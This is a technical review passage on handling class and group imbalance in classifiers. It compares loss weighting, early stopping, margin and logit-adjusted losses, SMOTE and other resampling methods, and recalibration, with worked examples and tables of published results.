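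Sakho and colleagues added a narrow peak of positives in the middle of a range where positives were otherwise very rare. Four-level trees trained without weights usually missed the peak and gave its cases too low a probability, while those trained with balancing weights detected it in nearly every configuration. Lowering the cut-off would not have had the same effect, because the unweighted trees had not separated the peak from its surroundings.

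Tests on four real data sets supported this. Weights made almost no difference in random forests with fully grown trees. When the trees had only two levels, weights improved the results on 284,315 credit card transactions, of which 0.2% were positive. Many of those positives lay close to each other and far from any negative, as they would in a peak. The analysis deals only with rare classes, but a small group's positives could form a similar peak if they shared unusual features. Weighting would then repair the kind of failure the simplicity account describes.

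### Why weights fade in flexible models

When a model can separate its training classes perfectly, there are no training errors for weighting to shift from one class to the other. Suppose the training set contains one negative applicant with a credit score of 4 and one positive applicant with a score of 6. Logistic regression sets the log-odds of a positive to a(score − c), where a is the slope and c is the boundary. Any boundary between 4 and 6 classifies both applicants correctly. With such a boundary, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the slope.

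If the positive applicant has weight w, and c always takes the best value for the current slope, then for large slopes

$$c\approx 5-\frac{\ln w}{2a}$$

The exact boundaries are as follows:

| Slope a | w = 1 | w = 9 | w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.78 | 4.53 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.77 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 4.98 | 4.95 |

At a slope of 2, the largest weight pushes the boundary past the negative applicant, so the classifier misclassifies them. As the slope grows, every column approaches 5, the maximum-margin (widest-gap) boundary, because the weight's fixed contribution, ln w, eventually becomes negligible.

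The same holds with many features. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the log loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin rule, whatever the weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this with whole-number weights. A weight of 9 is equivalent to nine copies of the same example, and copying examples doesn't move the ones closest to the boundary.

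### Cats, dogs and very long training

The proof covers linear models. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave the same way. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the network labelled more test images as dogs when dogs had more weight. After 1,000 epochs, the share it labelled as dogs had no clear relationship to the weights.

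The networks' predictions for individual images also converged. On average, 82% of 17 models trained with different loss weights made the same prediction for a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. This comparison somewhat understates the influence of the loss weights, because the first figure uses majority votes over nine runs and the second uses single runs, which are noisier.

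The effect of the weights also faded in text classification, but slowly. Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually train BERT on this task for three or four epochs, so the weights would normally still have an effect when training stops.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, preserved some of the effect of weighting the loss. In the example with two applicants, a penalty that held the slope at 5 would leave the boundary at 4.78 for a loss weight of 9. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, does not penalise large parameters, and it did not preserve the effect. The effect of a loss weight therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton ask how a developer should choose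 the two together. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect in a residual network, but they could not establish why.

The classes were equally common in these tests, so it did no harm when the weights stopped working. Byrd and Lipton also removed images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate, but the networks still assigned too many test images to the class with more training images.

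*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1. By about epoch 230, all the networks labelled roughly half the test images as dogs. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the weights' effect, but only when the training classes were balanced. When one class was 4, 8 or 16 times as common as the other, neither weights alone nor weights with L2 regularisation corrected the skew.

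That result casts doubt on regularisation as a remedy for imbalance. But Vo ran each setting only three times and tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might have worked. Weighting the loss did help on a small synthetic data set with two features and a 10 to 1 imbalance, for both logistic regression and a small neural network.

Both studies concern classes. For groups, Sagawa and colleagues had found that a reweighted loss helped small networks far more than large ones.

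### Stopping before the effect disappears

Weights influence the early part of training, so one remedy is to stop early. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues did this by keeping the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on held-out examples. Early stopping improved the weighted networks' test accuracy on imbalanced classes in CIFAR-10 and on groups in CelebA.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the benefit with a deliberately small model. It replaces the network's last hidden layer with a list of freely adjustable numbers for each training example, and it uses squared loss. The model then has to reproduce a matrix Z that records each example's class. Mathematically, Z breaks down into separate patterns, each of which distinguishes some classes from others. Each pattern has a singular value σ that measures how much of the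 matrix it accounts for, and the model learns pattern i at a time

$$T_i\propto\frac{1}{\sigma_i}$$

Take two common classes that are each R times as large as each of two rare classes. The singular value is √R for telling the common classes apart, √((R + 1)/2) for telling common from rare, and 1 for telling the rare classes apart. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size nearly equalise the learning times. For R = 10, the model gives these times in arbitrary units:

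| Distinction | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two common classes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Between common and rare classes | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between the two rare classes | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the time between learning the first and last distinctions, divided by the time taken to learn the first, is √R − 1, which grows without limit as the imbalance increases. Weighting the loss keeps this ratio at or below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Training reaches the same solution with or without weights, so the weights change only the order of learning.

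A small network followed the same sequence when trained on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without loss weighting, it separated the common digits from each other by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the rare digits from each other by step 183. With it, the network learned all these distinctions by about step 70, and accuracy on new examples of the rare digits also improved much earlier. The choice of digits affected the timing, but weighting helped the network learn the rare ones sooner in every combination Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried.

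The model is less informative about binary classifiers. They have only one distinction to learn, so one class can't fall behind the other in the way the table shows. The early fall in minority recall that Francazi and colleagues observed in two-class problems therefore requires their explanation, which is based on conflicting gradients.

In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained with a weighted loss from the start learned worse features than networks trained with an unweighted loss. They compared the features by training new linear classifiers on them with a large balanced data set. They therefore train without weighting first, then weight the loss in a final stage with a smaller step size. By then the network already has good features, and the final stage doesn't move its parameters very far. They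 developed this method for rare classes.

### Changing the shape of the loss

Early stopping limits how well the model fits the training data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues instead trace the problem to the log loss itself, which shrinks exponentially as an example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. They replace it with a loss that shrinks more slowly. If z is the model's score for the correct label, then above a chosen point β the loss is

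$$\ell(z)=\frac{1}{\left[z-(\beta-1)\right]^{\alpha}}$$

Gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimises the sum of each example's weight divided by its score to the power α. The weights remain in that sum permanently. For the applicants with scores of 4 and 6, take α = 1, β = 1 and a weight of 9 on the positive. The best boundary is the one where

$$\frac{6-c}{c-4}=\sqrt{9}=3$$

This gives c = 4.5 at every large slope, whereas under the log loss the boundary drifts back to 5.

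Wang, Chatterji and colleagues prove that the right weight for minority examples is roughly the cube of the imbalance ratio when the data form two clusters in a space with very many dimensions. For a 10-to-1 imbalance, the weight is therefore about 1,000 rather than 10. During training, the ratio of the majority's total gradient to the minority's is proportional to the imbalance ratio divided by the cube root of the weight, so cubing the imbalance ratio cancels its effect. Under suitable conditions, the error rate with these weights approaches zero as the amount of data grows. By contrast, the maximum-margin rule misclassifies at least one eighth of a balanced test set when the imbalance is severe enough.

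The weighted polynomial loss was compared with the weighted log loss on imbalanced classes, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on imbalanced groups, with a small CelebA subset whose rarest group had only 33 images. The networks were trained well past the point of fitting every training example. Those trained with the polynomial loss were significantly more accurate on both datasets, by as much as 9%, and larger weights increased their advantage. Training became unstable if the weights were too large, so the usual weights were raised only to the power 1.5 for the cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA. When training was stopped early for both losses, the difference on CelebA was no longer significant. Early stopping could therefore provide much of the polynomial loss's benefit on that dataset.

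### Larger margins for rare classes

Other methods directly ask for more space around the rare class. Cao and colleagues start from a theoretical limit on a class's error that is proportional to 1/(γ√n), where γ is the class's margin and n its number of training examples. Moving the boundary between two classes increases one margin by as much as it reduces the other, so the task is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}\qquad\text{with }\gamma_1+\gamma_2\text{ fixed}$$

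The solution makes each margin proportional to n to the power −1/4. With 9,000 negatives and 1,000 positives, the positives get a margin 1.73 times as large, which would put the boundary between scores of 4 and 6 at 4.73. To encourage such margins in a network with several classes, Cao and colleagues subtract an amount from the true class's output before computing the log loss:

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{z_y-\Delta_y}}{e^{z_y-\Delta_y}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}},\qquad\Delta_y=\frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}}$$

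Here z_j is the output for class j, y is the true class, and C is a constant that the developer tunes.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derive a different correction from the aim of minimising the average of the class error rates. If class y makes up a share π of the data, their method subtracts τ ln π from the trained model's output for that class, where τ is usually close to 1. With 10% positives and τ = 1, this adds ln 9 to the log-odds of a positive, exactly as a weight of 9 or a cut-off of 0.1 would. They also build the correction into training:

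$$\ell=\ln\left[1+\sum_{j\ne y}\left(\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y}\right)^{\tau}e^{z_j-z_y}\right]$$

With unlimited data, this loss leads to the lowest possible average of the class error rates, while Cao and colleagues' loss may not. Menon and colleagues recommend tuning τ because networks' probabilities are often badly calibrated.

Both corrections add a fixed amount to the outputs. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove that in linear models such additions fade for the same reason as weights. They combine all the options in one loss for labels y of +1 and −1 and a model output f:

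$$\ell=\omega_y\ln\left(1+e^{\iota_y}e^{-\Delta_y\,y f}\right)$$

Here ω is the weight, ι is an additive term, and Δ is now a multiplier. As training continues on separable data, ω and ι lose their effect, but the multipliers set the ratio of the two margins. In the example with two applicants, multipliers of 1/3 for positives and 1 for negatives give the positive applicant three times the margin of the negative one. The boundary therefore settles at 4.5, and it stays there because the multipliers' effect scales with the slope.

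The multipliers have a drawback early on. At the start of training, the gradient from each example is proportional to ωΔ, so a smaller multiplier for positives gives them less influence just when the majority already dominates. An addition ι can compensate during that period. Kini and colleagues therefore use both, and they also apply them to cells. Their results include the following accuracies, on classes in CIFAR-10 with a 100 to 1 imbalance and on the worst cell in Waterbirds:

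| Loss | CIFAR-10, sizes falling gradually | CIFAR-10, half the classes rare | Waterbirds, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 71.9% | 62.7% | 68.1% |
| Weights only | 72.6% | 67.3% | not reported |
| Additions only | 80.8% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Multipliers only | 79.6% | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| Additions and multipliers | 80.8% | 79.1% | 76.7% |

On Waterbirds, the additions did little and the multipliers helped, as the theory predicts for a long-trained network. On CIFAR-10, additions alone did better than multipliers alone, which suggests that those networks were still some way from the theoretical limit when training ended. Kini and colleagues chose the settings of the last three losses on the same CIFAR-10 images they used for testing, which favours those losses over the first two.

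It is less clear how much these methods improve on changing the cut-off. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* shows that, for two classes and a linear rule with an intercept, a larger margin shifts the boundary without rotating it, as changing the cut-off does. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) compares the corrections in a theoretical model with several classes. It finds that if all classes are equally easy to recognise, the best logit adjustment never has a higher worst-class error than the best margin adjustment.

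Evidence from biology suggests that the methods differ in practice. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses in nine settings. A weighted, class-balanced loss raised precision on rare classes by 0.031 and recall by 0.054 compared with the ordinary log loss. The margin loss from Cao and colleagues raised precision by 0.026 and recall by 0.040. Logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six, as expected from a lower cut-off. Moving a cut-off normally trades precision for recall, so the improvement in both indicates that the class-balanced and margin losses changed what the models learned.

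### Weighting only the last layer

A developer can also keep a trained network's features and retrain only its final layer, usually on a separate set of examples. That layer has far fewer parameters than the network, so it often cannot separate the new examples perfectly, and weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate which weight gives both classes the same error rate. They assume squared loss and two Gaussian classes, with d features and n examples. If π₊ is the minority's share, π₋ the majority's, and δ = d/n, the weight is

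$$\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}$$

The first term is the usual balancing weight. The second corrects for limited data and grows as the number of examples falls. With a minority of 10% and 100 features, the results are as follows:

| Examples | Minority examples | Weight for equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17 |
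| 600 | 60 | 49 |
| 500 or fewer | 50 or fewer | none |

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on hair type in CelebA, where 21% of people had straight hair, and on CIFAR-10 photographs, of which 9% showed aeroplanes and 91% trucks. Most of a network's features carry little information, so they counted only the combinations of features that accounted for 99% of the variance, three in CelebA and two in CIFAR-10. With 20 CelebA examples, the formula raised the weight from 3.8 to 5.3, and the larger weight gave much better accuracy on the class with the lower accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the formula's weight was not the best, perhaps because the retraining and test images differed slightly. The experiments tested weights only on classes, although the mathematics also allows weights on groups.

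The formula works only if δ is below 2π₊, so there must be more than half as many minority examples as features. With fewer, the minority's error rate stays above the majority's however large the weight. Weighting can then equalise the two rates only with fewer features or more minority examples.

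## Whether resampling restores minority predictions

Resampling removes majority examples from the training set or adds minority ones, leaving the loss unchanged. It usually makes a classifier predict the rare class more often. But with strong models on tabular data, lowering the cut-off for predicting the rare class generally works at least as well, and resampling tends to make that class's predicted probabilities too high. Resampling has clearer benefits for some simpler models and for flexible networks that rely on a shortcut.

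### Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE

Undersampling removes majority examples at random, and random oversampling copies minority examples. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which Chawla and colleagues published in 2002, creates new minority examples between existing ones. It takes a minority example x_i, picks one of its five nearest minority neighbours x_j, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

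$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad \lambda\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose one creditworthy applicant has an income of 30,000 dollars and savings of 4,000, and another has an income of 50,000 and savings of 10,000. With λ = 0.25, SMOTE adds a synthetic applicant with an income of 35,000 and savings of 5,500 and labels it creditworthy, without checking whether a real applicant with those figures would repay.

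For the 10,000 loan applicants, balancing the classes has these effects:

| Method | Negatives | Positives | Distribution of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | original |
| Undersampling | 1,000 | 1,000 | unchanged |
| Random oversampling | 9,000 | 9,000 (1,000 distinct) | unchanged |
| SMOTE | 9,000 | 9,000 (8,000 synthetic) | pulled inwards |

All three methods raise the share of positives from 10% to 50%. If the model fully adjusts to the new share, they have the same effect on its labels as a weight of 9 on positives or a cut-off of 0.1.

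SMOTE pulls the distribution inwards because a point between two examples is less extreme than at least one of them. If it chose partners at random from the whole minority class, the synthetic examples would have two thirds of the original variance. This is the average of (1 − λ)² + λ², where λ is how far the new point lies from one example to the other, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing near neighbours reduces this shrinkage, but in data with very many features the nearest neighbours are hardly closer than other examples. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Blagus and Lusa, who found that SMOTE lowered the variability of such data and worked less well than undersampling for most classifiers.

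Synthetic examples also cannot replace real ones. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, compare averages over SMOTE's examples with the true averages in the minority class. Their upper limit on the difference is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\left(\frac{k}{n_1}\right)^{1/d}$$

where n₁ is the number of real minority examples, k the number of neighbours and d the number of features. Creating more synthetic examples reduces neither term. With 100 real examples and five neighbours, the second term is 0.22 for two features and 0.74 for ten. Halving it with ten features would take 1,024 times as many real examples. The actual error can be well below this limit, but the formula shows why interpolation gets harder as the number of features grows.

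### Published claims for new versions of SMOTE

Researchers have proposed many variants of SMOTE and usually report that their variant outperforms the original. Intharah and colleagues collected comparisons from 29 papers, and the proposed method beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the 1,395 that had a clear winner. The advantage was much smaller for precision, with 62 wins and 47 losses.

These results probably overstate the improvement. In 35 of 71 studies, researchers used the evaluation data to choose the proposed method's settings or the amount of resampling. Only one study compared its method with class weights, and it found no advantage. Intharah and colleagues tested nine simple variants themselves with random forests and gradient boosting, and no variant's median difference from SMOTE was larger than 0.002 on either of two ranking measures.

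Of 110 published applications that Intharah and colleagues examined in full, 46 resampled the whole data set before setting aside test cases. SMOTE can then place training examples very close to the test cases it made them from, which makes a classifier look better than it is.

### SMOTE compared with a tuned cut-off

Many studies of resampling report the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. It can rise even if the model has learned nothing new. Suppose 10% of cases are positive and the two classes are Gaussian, with means two standard deviations apart. Lowering the cut-off on a perfectly calibrated model from 0.5 to 0.1 then raises the G-mean from 0.67 to 0.84, the highest value possible in this example, but the classifier labels far too many cases positive.

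ROC-AUC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, and in this example it is 0.92 throughout. PR-AUC also measures ranking, by summarising precision across all levels of recall.

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 data sets with six learning algorithms, or 636 pairs in all. SMOTE won these shares of the comparisons:

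| Measure | Share won by SMOTE |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F-measure | 61.8% |
| ROC-AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE thus changed the predicted labels much more reliably than it improved the ranking. A tuned cut-off without resampling beat SMOTE on the G-mean, by a median of 0.039 with random forests and 0.040 with gradient boosting. The comparison favours the tuned cut-off, because Intharah and colleagues chose it to maximise the G-mean and left the SMOTE models at a cut-off of 0.5. Still, it shows that developers can get the improvement in G-mean without synthetic data. Class weights gave about the same results as SMOTE.

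Across 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered the ROC-AUC of TabPFN-3.5 by a median of 0.017 and its PR-AUC by 0.032. TabPFN-3.5 is a successor to the pre-trained network that McDowell and colleagues tested with different cut-offs.

### Kovács's evidence for oversampling

Kovács (2019), in *An empirical comparison and evaluation of minority oversampling techniques*, tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets and reached a more favourable conclusion. He had no method of his own to promote. He used nearest neighbours, support vector machines, decision trees and a small neural network. According to Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE had a higher average than no oversampling on every measure for all four algorithms. Average ROC-AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees.

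ROC-AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so to produce these gains, oversampling must have improved the ranking itself on at least some data sets. For trees, a likely reason is that every case in a leaf gets the same score. If a tree stops splitting while a leaf still mixes a few positives with many negatives, it cannot rank those cases against each other. Extra positives make further splits worthwhile. In the work of Sakho and colleagues, weights similarly helped shallow trees find a narrow peak of positives.

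Kovács did not test a strong ensemble, class weights or a tuned cut-off. A 2022 study by Elor and Averbuch-Elor, which Intharah and colleagues also review, found that balancing helped weak learners but not strong ones. The two benchmarks may therefore disagree partly because they tested different algorithms.

It probably isn't the whole explanation, since the six algorithms that Intharah and colleagues used also included a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine. How the results are summarised also matters. Kovács averaged scores, so large gains on a few data sets could raise the overall average, whereas a count of wins gives a large gain no more weight than a tiny one. SMOTE could therefore help a great deal on some difficult data sets and make no difference on a typical one.

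### Effects on predicted probabilities

Balanced training data give a model the wrong base rate. If 4% of patients have a disease and a developer balances the classes, the odds of disease in the training data rise 24-fold. A model that fits those data well assigns a probability of 50% to a patient whose true risk is 4%, and 73% to one whose true risk is 10%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, studied this problem in logistic regression. Undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE all led to strong overestimates of the rare outcome's probability. None of them improved ROC-AUC, and moving the cut-off balanced the two kinds of error equally well. Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to machine-learning models in 2025. In every scenario, models trained without resampling were at least as well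 calibrated as those trained with it.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. The median change in ROC-AUC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, so the probabilities became less accurate.

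Undersampling noticeably raised ROC-AUC in one case, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. But PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

The detailed results also show that the damage depends on the model. These are Brier scores for four of the tasks (AutoGluon is a tool that combines several kinds of model automatically):

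| Task and model | No resampling | Random oversampling | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Survival in sepsis, gradient boosting | 0.067 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.226 |
| Low blood sugar, random forest | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.118 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.183 |

In the first two rows, all three methods do about equal damage, as expected if the model learns the false base rate of 50%. The sepsis model used only three features, so it had little ability to isolate individual patients. In the last two rows, oversampling barely changes the score but undersampling raises it about sevenfold.

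A likely reason is that flexible models can confine the effect of added examples to a small region. Copies of a patient have the same features, so a deep tree can fit them in one small leaf and leave its predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. Undersampling removes negatives everywhere, so the model cannot confine its effect in this way. This would also help explain why a tuned cut-off beat SMOTE on the G-mean for forests and boosting. If added positives affect predictions only near the original ones, the predicted probabilities for many unseen positives stay below 0.5.

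### How undersampling affects tree ensembles

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found the same contrast in random forests and gradient boosting. Liu measured expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into ten ranges and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, giving more weight to ranges with more cases. Three of the five data sets gave these results:

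| Data set | Negatives per positive | No resampling | Class weights | Random oversampling | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.3 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.181 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| Yeast genes | 70 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.395 |

Undersampling left only about 50 training examples in the yeast data, and Liu attributes most of the 0.395 error to the small sample. As evidence, Liu trained a forest on a random sample of the same size and got almost the same error, 0.397. But this sample also had equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the test can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of the false base rate.

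The base rate seems the more likely cause. Positives made up 1.4% of the original data. A model that learned nothing from the features of a balanced sample would predict about 50% for everyone, with an ECE of about 0.49. Fifty examples at the original ratio would typically contain at most one positive. A model trained on them would predict close to zero for almost everyone, so it would be fairly well calibrated but useless for finding positives.

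### Repairing the probabilities

Recalibration fits a curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities, using cases held back from training. Liu tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps. On the SMOTE models, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. Liu concludes that recalibration also repairs the damage from undersampling, but did not test it on undersampled models, so the severe error in the yeast data is not evidence that recalibration works.

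The recalibrated models were also better calibrated than models trained without resampling, whose ECE was 0.052. The comparison is uneven because Liu did not recalibrate the models trained without resampling, and gradient boosting was poorly calibrated to begin with.

Recalibration can also undo the increase in minority predictions that resampling is meant to produce. Once the probabilities again match the true base rate, fewer rare cases score above a cut-off of 0.5. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE raised the F-measure from 0.530 to 0.546, but Platt scaling then lowered it to 0.511. ROC-AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, slightly below its value without resampling, partly because Liu held back 30% of the training data for recalibration. A developer who wants both accurate probabilities and more positive labels still has to lower the cut-off.

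A developer who undersamples can in principle recover the original probabilities with a formula, because undersampling changes the odds by a known amount. When Liu applied this formula to gradient boosting trained with SMOTE, ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096 on average and from 0.035 to 0.082 on the Adult records. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes the distribution of the minority's features as well as the base rate, and the formula corrects only for the base rate.

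Overcorrection is another possible explanation. The formula assumes that the model has fully learned the false base rate, but SMOTE raised ECE on the Adult records by only 0.002 on average across the two kinds of ensemble. Applying the formula to models trained with random oversampling would help distinguish between the two explanations, because copying leaves the distribution of features unchanged.

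Other researchers are less confident than Liu about recalibration. Carriero and colleagues found that it could not always repair the damage from resampling. Andersen and colleagues recommend it if a developer has resampled the data, but they prefer training on the original data and did not compare recalibration methods. The findings are compatible, because the methods that Liu used can correct a general overestimate but cannot improve the ranking of cases. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE lowered AutoGluon's ROC-AUC from 0.84 to 0.73. Recalibration could have made those probabilities less extreme but could not have restored the ranking.

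Oversampling often worsens calibration, but not always. Intharah and colleagues identified 14 studies in a medical database that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Nine found that oversampling made calibration worse, four found no harm and one had mixed results.

### Adding positives to a disadvantaged group

Blanzeisky and Cunningham added positives specifically to the disadvantaged group instead of to the whole class. They tested three methods:

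- **SMOTE for one group:** create synthetic positives with SMOTE and keep only those that belong to the disadvantaged group.
- **Changing the label:** copy negatives from the disadvantaged group and relabel them positive.
- **Changing the group:** copy positives from the favoured group and record them as members of the disadvantaged group.

They call the last two methods counterfactual because each copy describes a case that did not occur. If the disadvantaged group has N positives, the basic procedure draws with replacement N examples from the chosen source. It changes their label or group, adds them to the original data and trains the classifier.

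In the loan data, each method would add 100 positives to the 100 already in group B. The group would then have 200 positives among 1,100 members, raising its base rate from 10% to 18.2%. A model that matched the new data perfectly would overstate the group's original base rate by 82%, so doubling the positives can easily overcorrect.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham first tried this doubling on their simulated university applicants, using a neural network and varying the class and group ratios. Changing the group gave underestimation scores from 0.21 to 3.3, so in some settings the network still predicted far too few positives for the disadvantaged group, and in others it predicted more than three times the actual number.

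They then used cross-validation on the training data to choose the number of added examples. In the setting they tested, SMOTE still did little to correct the under-prediction, while both counterfactual methods brought the score close to 1. Changing the group also raised balanced accuracy from 60.3% to 62.8%. No method was best on every data set. On the Adult records and the reoffending data, all three methods reduced under-prediction, though changing the group overshot by about 10% on Adult.

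A score near 1 is weak evidence that a method has taught the model anything useful, especially when a developer chooses the number of added examples to reach that score. Adding a copy of a rejected applicant, relabelled as admitted, gives the model two identical applicants with opposite labels. This pushes the predicted probability of admission towards 50% and can increase admissions without helping the model recognise qualified applicants.

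Changing the group is more informative if positives look similar in both groups, because the model can then learn from real positives in the favoured group. The gain in balanced accuracy suggests that this similarity partly held for the simulated applicants. Changing the group would work less well if positives look different in the two groups, as the answers of English learners and fluent pupils do in the science tests.

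SMOTE's weak effect in the tuned test is harder to explain, because adding enough positive examples to a group should raise the group's predicted probabilities even if those examples contain no new information. Blanzeisky and Cunningham do not give a reason for the weak effect.

Evidence from medicine on differences between groups is scarce. Intharah and colleagues found only five studies that compared such differences with and without oversampling. Four found no harm, and one had mixed results.

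### Making every cell the same size

Sagawa and colleagues had cut every cell of CelebA to the size of the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the same method on CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The CivilComments task is to detect abusive comments.

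They compared this method with undersampling the classes, and with drawing rare classes or cells more often during training, which works like random oversampling. They also compared it with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which keeps shifting weight to the cells with the highest loss. The table shows accuracy in the worst cell, averaged over the four data sets. The second column covers only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping.

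| Method | Best settings | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Classes undersampled | 69.6% | 61.1% |
| Classes drawn equally often | 76.2% | 69.7% |
| Cells drawn equally often | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Cells undersampled | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |

When all cells are the same size, a shortcut no longer predicts the label. With the best settings, oversampling rare cells and undersampling common ones gave the networks similar results. With weak regularisation, undersampling was far better.

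Undersampling to balance only the classes was worse than plain ERM, because it can remove many of the rarest examples. In Waterbirds, the larger class has 3,682 images, 184 of them in its rare cell. Cutting that class to 1,113 images, the size of the smaller one, would leave about 56 of those 184.

Discarding data can also hurt performance. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0%, while undersampling the cells reached only 68.9%. Sentences in that data set with words such as "never" are often contradictions, which gives classifiers a shortcut, but only about 7% of the examples contain such words. Balancing the cells therefore discards more than 95% of the training data to remove a shortcut that rarely applies. Idrissi and colleagues likewise suggest that simple balancing works best when the shortcut applies to most of the data.

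Their results also depended on knowing the groups in a separate validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-cell accuracy, the result for undersampled cells fell by 10.4 points. Good settings may also explain why plain ERM reached 79.7% accuracy in the worst cell of CelebA, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found accuracy below 50%.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing the groups can lower the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the features have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. The classifier's boundary depends on the training examples closest to it, and a larger group usually contains more extreme examples.

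The largest value in a group grows faster with group size when the distribution has heavy tails. If the chance of a value above x is 1/x², the largest of 100 values is typically around 10, and the largest of 9,000 is around 95. For a standard normal distribution, the figures are only about 2.5 and 3.8. Heavy tails therefore let extra majority examples push the boundary much further into the minority's region. Making the groups the same size removes this advantage. The proof concerns linear classifiers, so it does not establish that heavy tails explain the results for deep networks.

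### Resampling as a test of the four accounts

Resampling could increase minority predictions under any of the four accounts, so a developer cannot identify the cause from recall alone. If resampling raises recall but not ROC-AUC, and lowering the cut-off on the original model does equally well, the cut-off account is enough to explain the increase. This was the usual result for random forests and gradient boosting on tabular data.

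These experiments support the loss account less than they may seem to. Class weights and SMOTE had similar effects, as the loss account predicts, but the cut-off account predicts this too. An improvement in ranking would be better evidence that the majority had distorted what the model learned. Kovács found such improvements with decision trees and support vector machines. These improvements are consistent with a combination of the loss and simplicity accounts, in which a limited model cannot fit everything and the balance of the training data determines which patterns it fits. A developer could test this by making the model more flexible and checking whether the benefit of oversampling disappears.

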